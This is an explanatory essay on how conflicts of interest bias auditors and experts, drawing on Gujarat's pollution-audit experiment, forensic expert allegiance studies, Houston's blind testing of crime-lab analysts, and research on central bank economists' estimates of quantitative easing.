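The researchers measured false reporting as the gap between the share of auditors' readings that met the legal limit and the share of matching back-check readings that did. In the control group, 55.7 per cent of back-check readings met the limit, and the auditors' share was 28.8 percentage points higher. The new system cut that gap by about four fifths.

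| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Excess of readings within the limit, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Excess of readings just under the limit, in percentage points | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The gap in compliance closed completely for air pollutants, but about 11 percentage points remained for water. Even for air, auditors under the new system still put 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

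Temporary clean-ups on audit day can explain only a small part of the gap between auditors' readings and back-checks in the control group. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were, so a plant could have run its filters for the audit and turned them off afterwards, making an honest reading look false. But plants under the new system had the same notice, and more reason to do this once they could no longer choose their auditor, yet their gap was far smaller.

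About 30 per cent of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and this share did not differ significantly between the groups. When the researchers reweighted the data to make the plants that filed resemble the whole sample, the estimated fall in false reporting hardly changed.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system than when they worked under the old one. This is strong evidence that the new rules changed what firms reported and did not merely attract more honest firms. A within-firm comparison using only readings matched to back-checks also points to more accurate reporting, but it is less precise, and chance could account for the result.

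### Less pollution, mostly at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. In the half of the sample that was not also in a separate trial of extra inspections, they estimated that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen a discharge uses up in the water it enters, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and the average back-check reading at plants whose waste water received no further treatment was 191.

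The drop came mainly from water pollution; the change in air pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The drop also depended partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were bad too.

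The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up were those furthest over the limit, apparently because plants only slightly over it had little to fear from a more accurate audit. When the board's inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent.

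The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and that the reduced pollution was worth about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive because they had to borrow estimates of the harm done by pollution and counted only part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Which part did the work

The new system changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who could re-measure pollution, all at the same plants. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. It doesn't show, for instance, what would have happened if plants had kept choosing their auditors but paid them through a central pool.

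Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept both the higher fee and a bribe. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their own auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than the cost of sampling would still have a reason to invent readings. This reasoning is persuasive, but the trial did not test it.

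Of the reforms, pay for accuracy has the best separate evidence because it began a year after the others. Under the new system, reported pollution fell gradually during the first year, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump in the control group. But the researchers also reallocated auditors at the start of the second year and introduced the bonus formula by applying it to the first year's readings. Seeing the formula applied may have persuaded auditors that someone was comparing the numbers, regardless of the size of the bonus.

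The evidence on back-checks is weaker, and the researchers call it tentative. Late in the trial, audit firms that had recently had a back-check at one of their control plants began to report more accurately at control plants. The researchers think the firms had learned that they might be checked there too.

They could also rule out the explanation that better-paid auditors are more honest simply because they are better off. A firm working under both systems had the extra income whichever system it was reporting under, yet it reported differently under each. The new system paid about 21,000 rupees more per audit than the old one, but that was not enough to cover the added costs of an auditor who had previously neither travelled to the plant nor taken real samples, since doing both cost about 26,000 rupees.

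No separate evidence supports random assignment, so the case for it rests on the argument about leniency and on the success of the whole package.

### What the regulator did with the result

The board's leadership formally approved a revised audit scheme in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for the study. The revised scheme assigned auditors at random, set their fee in advance and had academic auditors recheck their work. 3ie does not list pay for accuracy, the part with the best separate evidence, among the changes.

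Adopting the scheme did not guarantee the same results. During the trial, outside researchers ran the draw and supplied the money, and everyone knew the arrangement would last two years. A permanent scheme gives plants and auditors time to find ways round it. Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

India's national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. They provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, and supplement the existing regulators without replacing them. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can still hire auditors to check their own compliance. Wherever regulators rely on those audits, the old conflict of interest could return. Law and Other Things'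 *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* adds that the rules leave gaps in transparency and in who holds which powers that could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### More inspections, chosen at random

The board could have sent out more of its own inspectors instead of repairing the private audits. The same economists tested this in a parallel trial with 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit study (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the rate of inspection at half of the plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

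Leniency towards the plants with extra inspections is unlikely to explain the weak result, because the officials who decided on penalties did not know whether a report came from one of these plants (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*). The researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their legal obligations, but the letter had no significant effect.

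Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections did little because they went to the wrong plants. Random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. When it chose, the board inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the trial's data, the researchers estimate that inspections the board chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

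That figure comes from a simulation, because no group of plants received extra inspections that the board chose itself. The trial therefore cannot show directly whether giving the board more discretion would have worked as well as the audit reform. The researchers did find that the board had poor information about which plants were dirty and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, which suggests a limit to what discretion could achieve. Accurate audits would supply some of the missing information.

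Assigning auditors at random improved the audits because plants could no longer use what they knew to pick an auditor who would give a low reading. Choosing plants at random weakened the inspections because inspectors who can choose where to go are usually looking for high readings.

### What made the cure possible

The reform depended on measurements that someone else could repeat. A college could return to the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later. The auditors' reports also gave advice on pollution control, which the back-checks did not test.

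Having many similar plants also helped. About nine in ten were textile factories, so one flat fee could cover most audits, and an auditor could move to a new plant without much preparation. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors must spend time learning a client's books, so their assignments might need to last longer than a year. Random assignment would be even harder to arrange for auditors of AI companies, because there are few such companies and their systems are very different.

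Finally, someone with authority had to take the choice of auditor away from the plants. In Gujarat a court had already made the audits compulsory, and the board was willing to try a new system and could close plants that refused to file. Such willingness seems to be rare. In every other market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The United States rewrote its rules for company auditors in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, argued for making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress left that out of the law.

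## Forensic experts and the side that hires them

Gujarat's auditors must have known that they were inventing many of their readings. Expert witnesses in American courts usually believe what they report, but their findings can still favour the side that hired them. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders and defendants for legal cases.

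### The same files, scored for two clients

Some American states can confine a sex offender indefinitely after he has served his sentence if they consider him too dangerous to release. The prosecution and the defence may each hire an expert to score how dangerous he is, and in real cases each expert's score tends to favour the side that hired them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether being hired by one side causes experts to give different scores.

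According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered experts free training in two scoring instruments if they would come back a few weeks later to score case files for $100 each. The 118 experts who signed up came from 15 states, and 108 of them returned. A retired lawyer then spent about 15 minutes telling them about a large legal case, which was invented. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. Everyone scored the same three files, taken from old cases, and some also scored a fourth, about an offender with very few psychopathic traits. Only four experts guessed that they had been deceived, and the researchers discarded their scores.

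One instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), is scored from 0 to 40 and requires the expert to judge an offender's personality. The other, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts in the record, such as age and past convictions.

On all three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap Murrie and colleagues found was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, with a gap that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with half the time if there were no gap.

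A court usually hears one expert from each side, so the researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29 per cent of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher on the PCL-R. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. Six points can matter a great deal, because a score of 30 or more usually marks an offender as dangerous.

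The Static-99R scores differed in the same direction but by less, and *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) found a statistically significant gap in only one of the four files. The likely reason is that PCL-R scorers must judge, for example, whether an offender is "glib" or "superficially charming", and two honest experts can disagree about that. A count of past convictions, as in the Static-99R, leaves much less room for disagreement. This pattern fits motivated reasoning, but it would also fit an expert who deliberately skews scores only where nobody can prove them wrong.

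The gap between the two sides could come from loyalty, hope of future fees or hearing one side's account first, because the lawyer gave each group a pep talk suited to its side and hinted at more work if the job went well. The results show how far apart the two sides were but not which side's scores were less accurate, because no experts worked for a neutral court and the right scores are unknown.

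### Experts who choose their clients

In real cases, lawyers can also pick experts who already lean their way. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that their earlier studies of real cases could not separate the effect of this selection from the effect of being on a side. The experiment removed selection by assigning experts to sides at random, but both effects can operate in court.

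Experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases, and measured their support for the penalty on a scale from 1 to 9. The 140 who would work for either side or the court averaged 3.33, the 18 who would refuse only the prosecution averaged 2.04, and the 42 who would refuse everyone averaged 2.69. Nobody would refuse only the defence. Without the 42 who would refuse everyone, the remaining pool of experts is somewhat more supportive of the death penalty. Neal measured what experts said they would do, and did not test whether their attitudes changed any finding.

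Later experiments on allegiance have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports an experiment in which 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany read a summary of a child sexual abuse case. The researchers told them that they were working for the defence, for the accessory prosecution (which joins the public prosecutor's case) or for the court. The three groups gave the child's statement similar credibility ratings, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those working for the accessory prosecution did. The side that hires an expert can therefore affect the expert's reasons without changing the conclusion, and a judge reads both. More than half of the participants were students, and they earned at most seven euros, so the experiment is weaker evidence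 about working experts than the American one.

Experts' bias seems to depend partly on the quality of the evidence. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises an experiment by Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter, who had 100 specialists in witness suggestibility review a police interview with a young child. Allegiance was more likely when the interview was flawed, which is also when a court most needs an expert.

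### A bias that experts see in other people

Neither experience nor specialty predicted the size of the gap in the 2013 experiment. When Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias, experts in public jobs named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. "Basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them," Murrie told Pacific Standard.

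*Cognitive bias and blindness* (Kukucka et al., 2017) reports the same blind spot in a survey of 403 forensic examiners from 21 countries. Many acknowledged bias in other examiners but not in themselves. Most thought they were immune to bias or could overcome it by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing. These answers are the best evidence that the experts are sincere, though people who shade their findings on purpose would presumably also deny being biased.

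In several experiments, deliberate efforts to weigh the evidence carefully did little or nothing to reduce the bias. Otzipka and Volbert gave half of their participants a method that Richards Heuer designed for his fellow intelligence analysts. The user lists every plausible explanation, compares each piece of evidence with each explanation in a grid, drops the evidence that fits all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method had no significant effect on the ratings or the choice of evidence. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two experiments by Sauerland and colleagues, in which neither instructions to weigh both sides nor a set of alternative scenarios reduced the bias. When Arbiyah and colleagues combined two of their experiments, alternative scenarios made a very small difference, but in one of the two, letters from the two sides had not created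 any allegiance.

### A DNA mixture without the story

DNA analysis can require such judgements too, though many people regard it as free of them. When a sample mixes DNA from several people, an analyst has to decide which faint signals are real and which contributors could have produced them. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, had analysts reread one such mixture from a gang rape case in Georgia.

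One of the attackers had agreed to testify against other men in return for a lighter sentence. Those men denied taking part, and his testimony was inadmissible under state law without corroborating evidence. The analysts in the original case concluded that the DNA could not exclude those men. Even an "inconclusive" result would probably have kept his testimony out of court.

Dror and Hampikian gave the DNA data to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory, with about nine years of experience on average. The analysts received the profiles of the victim and three suspects and technical details such as the concentration of DNA, but did not hear about the plea bargain. For one suspect, 12 of the 17 concluded that the DNA excluded him, four found it inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts.

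The disagreement among the 17 analysts is solid evidence of subjectivity, because they all worked in the same laboratory and followed the same guidelines. The evidence that the story biased the original analysts is weaker, because nobody randomly assigned analysts to hear it or not, and the original laboratory may have had different rules or habits. Dror and Hampikian write only that the context "may have influenced" the result, and they caution that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework. They also limit the finding to difficult samples; a full profile from one person leaves an analyst far less to decide.

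They also report that John Butler, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sent identical mixture data to many volunteer laboratories. For the same profile, one laboratory's statistic was 1 in 434,600 and another's was about 1 in 1.2 quadrillion, nearly three billion times smaller. These laboratories had no side to please, but an analyst who did could find support for either conclusion within the range of accepted practice.

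### Laboratories with a stake in the verdict

Many American forensic laboratories belong to police departments or other law enforcement agencies, so their analysts may share an employer with the detectives on a case and hear the detectives' theory of it. In 2009, a US National Academy of Sciences report warned that forensic scientists are prone to bias partly because they aren't independent of the people who request their work. It recommended removing laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors.

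Some laboratories also had a direct financial interest in convictions. In *The Criminal Justice System Creates Incentives for False Convictions*, Koppl and the criminologist Meghan Sacks (2013) found that at least 14 states had laws that partly funded public crime laboratories through fees charged only to convicted defendants. They argued, in a passage that Reason quotes, that the laboratory in effect got a bonus for each conviction. Reason's *Crime Labs Have Financial Incentives for False Positives on DUI Tests* puts North Carolina's fee at $600. According to a passage in Komorn Law's *Study Finds That State Crime Labs Are Paid Per Conviction*, the Acadiana laboratory in Louisiana received $10 for a guilty plea or verdict, and court costs were "the only stable source" of its funding.

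By 2019, researchers had counted 17 such states. In one of them, Tennessee, fees from drink-driving convictions alone had brought in more than $22 million over 11 years.

A fee on conviction is the opposite of the fixed fee in Gujarat's reform. But a salaried analyst may never think about where the laboratory's money comes from, and accurate tests would have led to most of these convictions anyway. Koppl and Sacks showed that laboratories had an incentive, but finding out whether it affected results would require comparing false positives at laboratories with and without such fees. They assumed an error rate of 3 per cent when they warned that 33,000 innocent people a year could go to prison.

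### Taking the laboratory away from the police

Houston went further than most cities in following the 2009 recommendation. News reports had called its police laboratory the worst in the country, and the Texas Observer's *How Peter Stout Turned Around Houston's Crime Lab* (2022) describes a leaky roof and under-qualified staff who had lied about their credentials. The city created the Houston Forensic Science Center, a non-profit local government corporation with a nine-member board. In 2014 the center took over the crime laboratory, the crime scene unit and parts of the identification division from the police, according to WebsEdge's *An Independent Crime Lab in Houston*.

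A police chief can no longer punish staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center for an unwelcome result. But the laboratory still serves the Houston police, according to its website, so officers still decide what evidence to send and can pass on their suspicions with it. The experts in the 2013 experiment had no lasting tie to the prosecution or the defence, yet a short talk with a lawyer was enough to shift their scores. Independence from the police therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved.

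### Hiding what the analyst does not need

Another remedy is to control what the analyst knows and when. In 2008 a group that included Koppl and the biologist Dan Krane proposed "sequential unmasking" for DNA work. The analyst examines the crime-scene sample and records what it shows before she sees the suspect's profile, so any later change to her interpretation is visible. An analyst who already knows the profile may accept or dismiss a faint signal depending on whether it matches the suspect. Krane calls the idea controversial, although it only changes the order of work.

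Dror and Hampikian's 17 analysts lacked this protection. They knew nothing about the plea bargain, but they had the suspects' profiles from the start.

The main objection is that context can be useful. A DNA analyst needs to know how much DNA the sample contained, and a firearms examiner may need to know that a bullet hit a wall before it reached the laboratory. Hiding everything would lead to more honest mistakes. A laboratory can reduce this problem by having a case manager read the whole file and pass on only what bears on the test, but this requires another member of staff, who has to judge what is relevant. A confession is easy to rule out, since it has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match.

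Less information can be withheld from forensic psychologists, because an offender's history is the evidence they assess. They could still work without knowing who is paying them if a court or an intermediary passed on the file. This would address bias toward the paying side, but not bias in a file that one side had put together.

None of this stops an analyst who knowingly breaks the rules. *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a former DNA analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation pleaded guilty to four felonies in June 2026, after investigators had accused her of cutting corners and ignoring testing protocols. In September a court sentenced her to 10 years in prison. *Colorado crime analyst sentenced to 10 years for manipulating DNA* (Miller, 2026) reports that her tampering had upended convictions and forced reductions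 in some defendants' sentences.

### Tests hidden in ordinary casework

Accredited laboratories have to test their analysts every year, but the analysts usually know they are being tested and may take more care than usual. The tests can also be poor. *Fault Lines in Forensic Proficiency Testing* (Barra, 2026) summarises a critique by Scurich and colleagues of a 2023 commercial firearms test. About 20 per cent of the bullet comparisons in question were false positives, meaning that examiners matched bullets from different guns. Scurich and colleagues also fault such tests for using easy items and scoring answers by consensus, so the results, good or bad, are weak evidence of accuracy in real cases.

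The Houston laboratory hides its tests instead. Staff in its quality division make up a case, prepare evidence with a known answer, and submit it through the usual channels, so the analyst handles it like any other case. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the checker already knows the answer and needs no second measurement.

*The Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the division submitted 973 of these cases from 2015 to 2018, and that analysts completed 901. All the results were satisfactory, and analysts recognised only 51 cases, about 6 per cent, as tests. The tests also revealed two areas for improvement.

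Fingerprint examiners worked on 144 hidden test cases containing 376 prints over about two and a half years. They made no false identifications, as Ray and Langenburg note in a podcast on the results. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report in *Blind testing in firearms* that none of the 570 decisions in 51 cases completed by June 2021 was unsatisfactory.

These are good results, but the samples are small. If *n* independent tests produce no errors, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Decisions within a single case are not independent, so it is safer to use the number of cases as *n*. This gives an upper limit of about 2 per cent for false identifications in fingerprint cases and about 6 per cent for errors in firearms cases.

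"Satisfactory" also allows for a lot of caution. In 40.3 per cent of the firearms comparisons that had a definite right answer, the examiners reported that they could not tell. That can be the honest answer, because the marks on a bullet may be too poor to compare. But an examiner can also answer "inconclusive" whenever the evidence favours the suspect, and those answers will never be recorded as errors. In the Georgia case, a finding of "inconclusive" instead of "excluded" would have deprived the suspect of evidence in his favour.

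The Houston results therefore show that the laboratory rarely gives wrong answers, but not that its examiners are unbiased. To measure bias, the quality division could send in the same evidence twice, once with a note that the suspect has confessed and once without. Unbiased examiners would give about the same share of matches, exclusions and inconclusive answers with the note as without it.

### What hidden tests cost

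Mock cases take analysts' time away from real ones. Firearms work is especially slow. According to slides in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), test-firing a gun takes about half a day and each comparison takes about a day. In 2025 the quality division submitted about 320 mock cases, including 156 in toxicology, 36 in DNA and 12 in firearms. Firearms examiners analysed only one mock case that year. DNA analysts finished 73, about twice as many as they received, presumably because they were working through older ones. When a mock case waits months for analysis, any fault it could reveal also takes longer to find.

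The division also arranged 41 blind verifications in 2025, in which a second examiner repeats a comparison without knowing the first one's conclusion. Because an expert can still distort a sound result when explaining it to a jury, staff monitored 95 per cent of their colleagues' testimony.

Hidden tests can also cause errors. The Houston laboratory reported to the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025), which oversees the state's laboratories, that it had accidentally uploaded two mock DNA profiles to CODIS, the national database police use to look for suspects. In April 2025 the commission accepted the laboratory's explanation and corrective measures and took no further action.

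Most other laboratories would find such a programme harder to run. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* notes that many have no separate quality division to invent test cases and keep them secret. It argues that similar programmes are still possible across the country, and that Houston's would be stronger if accreditation bodies required rigorous blind testing. Some laboratories have shown interest, but Neuman and colleagues found few others that publish the results of blind tests. In most American cities, defence lawyers still have no such record of how often the local laboratory makes mistakes.

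## Central bank economists judging their own bank's policy

Central bank economists study many questions to which nobody knows the right answer, such as how much a country would have produced if its central bank had acted differently. Their findings on these questions cannot be checked the way the Houston laboratory tests its analysts, because that requires someone at the laboratory to know the right answer. The closest available check is to compare their findings with those of economists who work elsewhere.

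Central banks are among the best protected public bodies, because ministers have a reason to misuse interest rates. A cut before an election makes borrowing cheaper and soon raises employment, while the inflation it causes comes later. Most rich countries therefore let the central bank set rates without a minister's permission and give its governors fixed terms, and a 2026 ruling left the US Federal Reserve's protection in place. These rules also shield the bank's researchers from politicians, but not from the governors whose policies they assess. Lippmann wanted investigators to have different chiefs from the people who carry out policy, but in a central bank both answer to the same board.

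### Buying bonds with new money

Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks worked mainly by changing a single policy interest rate, as the Fraser Institute's *Central bank forays into unconventional monetary policies* describes. When the crisis pushed those rates close to zero, further cuts could do little. The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and later the European Central Bank (ECB) turned to quantitative easing (QE), which means creating money to buy large amounts of long-term assets, mostly government bonds. Heavy buying raises the price of bonds, which lowers long-term interest rates. A bond that pays £5 a year for ever yields 5 per cent if bought for £100, but 4 per cent if bought for £125. Cheaper borrowing should lead firms and households to spend more.

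To measure the effect of QE, an economist has to estimate what would have happened without it. One common method, vector autoregression, starts from how output, prices and interest rates have moved together in the past. Another, the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, simulates an economy from assumptions about how households and firms behave. With either method, the economist makes dozens of defensible choices, and someone who hopes for a particular answer can make several of them in its favor without writing anything false.

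### Fifty-four studies, sorted by employer

In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) asked whether an economist's employer predicts what they find about quantitative easing (QE). They searched two research databases with 40 keywords, then followed the references and citations of every relevant paper. This produced 54 studies of how QE and similar policies affected output or prices in the United States, Britain or the euro area. Two teams of two economists coded each study independently, then met to settle their differences. They recorded only the result that each paper presented as its main one.

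The programmes differed in size, so the researchers rescaled the estimates to purchases worth 1 per cent of a country's GDP. The peak effect is the most that output or prices rose above the level they would otherwise have reached. The researchers looked up where each of the 116 authors worked when the paper first came out. In the table, a "central bank paper" is one with at least one author from a central bank.

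| Per 1 per cent of GDP in purchases | Central bank papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean peak effect on output | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| Median peak effect on output | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| Mean peak effect on prices | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Median peak effect on prices | 0.15% | 0.04% |
| Share reporting a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
| Share reporting a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

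The average central bank paper implies that £20 billion of QE in a £2 trillion economy would raise annual output by about £5.6 billion at the peak, compared with about £2.2 billion for the average paper from elsewhere. A government deciding whether to rely on QE or public spending in the next recession would want to know which figure to believe.

The second column rests on very few papers, since only 13 of the 54 had no central bank author. Fabo and colleagues also classed almost everyone outside central banks as an academic, whoever employed them. After allowing for the country, the number of authors and their experience, they found that papers written wholly by central bankers reported a peak effect on output 0.15 percentage points larger than papers with no central bank author. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5 per cent of the time, so this evidence is borderline, but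 the evidence on prices was stronger.

Outsiders disputed how the researchers had coded some papers. The researchers changed the disputed entries and reran everything. The average effects on output stayed at 0.28 and 0.11, but the shares of papers reporting a significant effect on output moved to 95 and 55 per cent. Many results became somewhat weaker, but the main conclusions did not change.

The wording of the abstracts also differed. Fabo and colleagues listed adjectives that make QE sound effective, such as "sizable", and adjectives that make it sound feeble, such as "negligible". They scored each abstract by subtracting the share of feeble adjectives from the share of effective ones. Central bankers scored 0.85 standard deviations higher, and they used more favourable language even when they reported effects on output of the same size. Two existing word lists showed no significant difference.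 Fabo and colleagues reject those lists because they omit words such as "large" and "significant". That is a fair reason, but the finding still depends on a list they wrote themselves.

Central bankers also chose different methods. They were about 32 percentage points more likely to use a DSGE model rather than a vector autoregression, and about 20 points less likely to apply the strict 95 per cent standard when judging whether an effect could be due to chance. Both differences are only weakly significant. The choice of model does not explain the gap, since controlling for it widened the gap in most comparisons. The looser standard may help explain why every central bank paper reported a statistically significant effect.

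In papers covering more than one country, the researchers did not find that economists were most generous about their own bank's programme, although there were few such papers. This counts against the idea that the economists were simply protecting their employer. A general faith in central banking would fit the result better.

### Larger effects and better jobs

The researchers also tested whether authors who reported larger effects advanced further in their careers. They placed job titles on a six-step scale, where one step might be the move from economist to senior economist. They found 33 cases, involving 27 people, in which an author stayed in central banking and had a recorded career update within five years of the paper's release. Nineteen of these were promotions, four were demotions and ten left the author at the same rank. An author whose estimate of the peak effect on output was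 one standard deviation higher rose about 0.6 of a step further. The link was stronger for authors who were already senior.

The evidence that central banks promote economists for favorable findings is thin for such a damaging claim. The link is no longer statistically significant when the sample includes authors with no recorded career update, which Fabo and colleagues attribute to people neglecting their online CVs. Estimates of the policy's effect on prices did not predict promotion. The researchers also point out that an economist devoted enough to the bank to shade a result might work harder in other ways and be promoted for that.

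A researcher has a career motive to avoid awkward findings if she suspects they might hurt her chances, even if no one punishes honest work. The 2020 draft of *Fifty Shades of QE* says its authors knew of no central bank that had punished such work. Her superiors may have the same motive. The draft gives the hypothetical example of a head of research who would rather not defend an inconvenient paper before the board, and who suggests that a different specification, or just a differently worded abstract, would make it stronger. The researcher could accept this as ordinary editing, which it often would be.

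### What the managers think of QE

If managers influence findings, economists should find smaller effects from QE at central banks whose managers dislike it. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, is a test case because its president at the time, Jens Weidmann, publicly opposed QE, and two earlier leaders, Axel Weber and Jürgen Stark, reportedly gave up positions at the ECB in protest. Before any adjustment for programme size, papers with Bundesbank authors estimated a peak effect on output 0.88 percentage points below the academics' average. The estimates were 0.44 points above that average in papers from other euro-area central banks and 0.69 points above it in papers from central banks elsewhere.

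The reversal is striking, but it rests on only two Bundesbank papers on output, and the difference is not significant by the researchers' stricter test. On prices, Bundesbank authors reported larger effects than academics did. Fabo and colleagues think this also fits their explanation, since many Germans feared that QE would cause too much inflation. They may be right, but an explanation that can account for both low estimates for output and high estimates for prices is easy to fit after the results are known.

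The researchers also surveyed the heads of research at 54 central banks in 2020. The 24 who replied worked at banks that together employed more than 750 research economists. Managers assigned topics at least sometimes at 17 of these banks and reviewed every draft before release at nine. The head of research approved every paper at 16, and the bank's board took part in approval at least sometimes at eight. University managers rarely assign topics, review drafts or approve papers.

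Much of this work surely improves the papers. The survey does not distinguish a research director who helps with the statistics from a senior manager who worries about headlines, and few of the surveyed banks employed anyone who wrote the 54 studies. But 18 of the 24 banks said they at least sometimes refuse to release a paper because its results are "not robust or not significant". This could skew the published findings even if all the researchers are candid and the managers care only about quality, because a bank that holds back insignificant results will publish mostly significant ones. Readers outside the bank would see a series of studies agreeing that the policy worked.

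Officials can also obstruct research more crudely, by blocking its publication. Fabo and colleagues cite a World Bank study which found that deposits in financial havens jumped after the World Bank paid aid to poor countries, suggesting that local elites were taking some of the money. The study passed internal peer review, but *The Economist* reported that higher officials then blocked it. It was published in February 2020 after a long delay.

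### A reply about outliers

In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Weale and Wieladek (2022) reproduced the original figures from the published data, then questioned the method behind them. Ordinary regression fits the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. A paper four units from the line therefore counts sixteen times as much as a paper one unit away, so a few extreme papers can pull the line towards them.

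If five central bank papers estimate the effect of QE at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the mean is 0.3, higher than four of the five estimates, while the median is 0.2. Robust regression similarly limits the influence of outliers when comparing groups. Median regression does this by adding up the errors without squaring them. Weale and Wieladek also used MM and MS regression, two versions of a method that goes further and gives the most distant papers little or no weight.

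The table shows the gap in peak effects between papers written only by central bankers and papers with no central bank author, using the original study's controls. Each *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two groups did not really differ.

| Method | Gap for output | *p* | Gap for prices | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.152 | 0.06 | 0.200 | 0.01 |
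| Ordinary regression without the most extreme estimates | 0.097 | 0.08 | 0.146 | 0.004 |
| Median regression | 0.041 | 0.59 | 0.069 | 0.38 |
| MS regression | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.044 | 0.72 |

Across all the versions Weale and Wieladek tried, the gap between the two groups' estimates shrank by about half on average with median regression and by about three quarters with the MM and MS methods. The gap was significant at the 5 per cent level in only two of the 24 median regressions, and chance alone would produce about one. They conclude that the data cannot rule out equal estimates from the two groups.

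Failing to rule out equality is far from showing it, especially with so few papers. The second row of the table also provides some support for the original study. Removing the single most extreme price estimate reduced the gap for prices by about a quarter but strengthened the evidence for it, so one outlying paper cannot explain that result. The gap for output is much less robust.

The finding about wording held up under every method. The finding about careers is less secure than Weale and Wieladek suggest when they call it robust in their short summary, *Fifty shades of QE revisited*. They could not apply the robust methods to promotions in their full paper, because job ranks move in whole steps. When they re-estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole papers, the *p*-value for the main result on promotions rose from about 0.02 to about 0.10.

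### Whether extreme papers deserve less weight

The original team replied in a rejoinder, also called *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues, 2023). They examined the extreme papers one by one and saw no reason to discount them. The five with the largest peak effects on output had all appeared in respectable journals and had been cited more than 200 times on average. All ten of the largest estimates came from papers with a central bank author, while four of the five smallest came from papers without one.

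Fabo and colleagues also showed that policymakers use these papers. In 2012 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, cited a Fed study when he said that QE may have raised American output by almost 3 per cent and added more than 2 million jobs. The paper that found the largest effect on prices had only eight academic citations, but the Bank of England had used its model for policy analysis. Fabo and colleagues argue that giving such papers less weight would be as foolish as giving less weight to big earthquakes when studying earthquakes.

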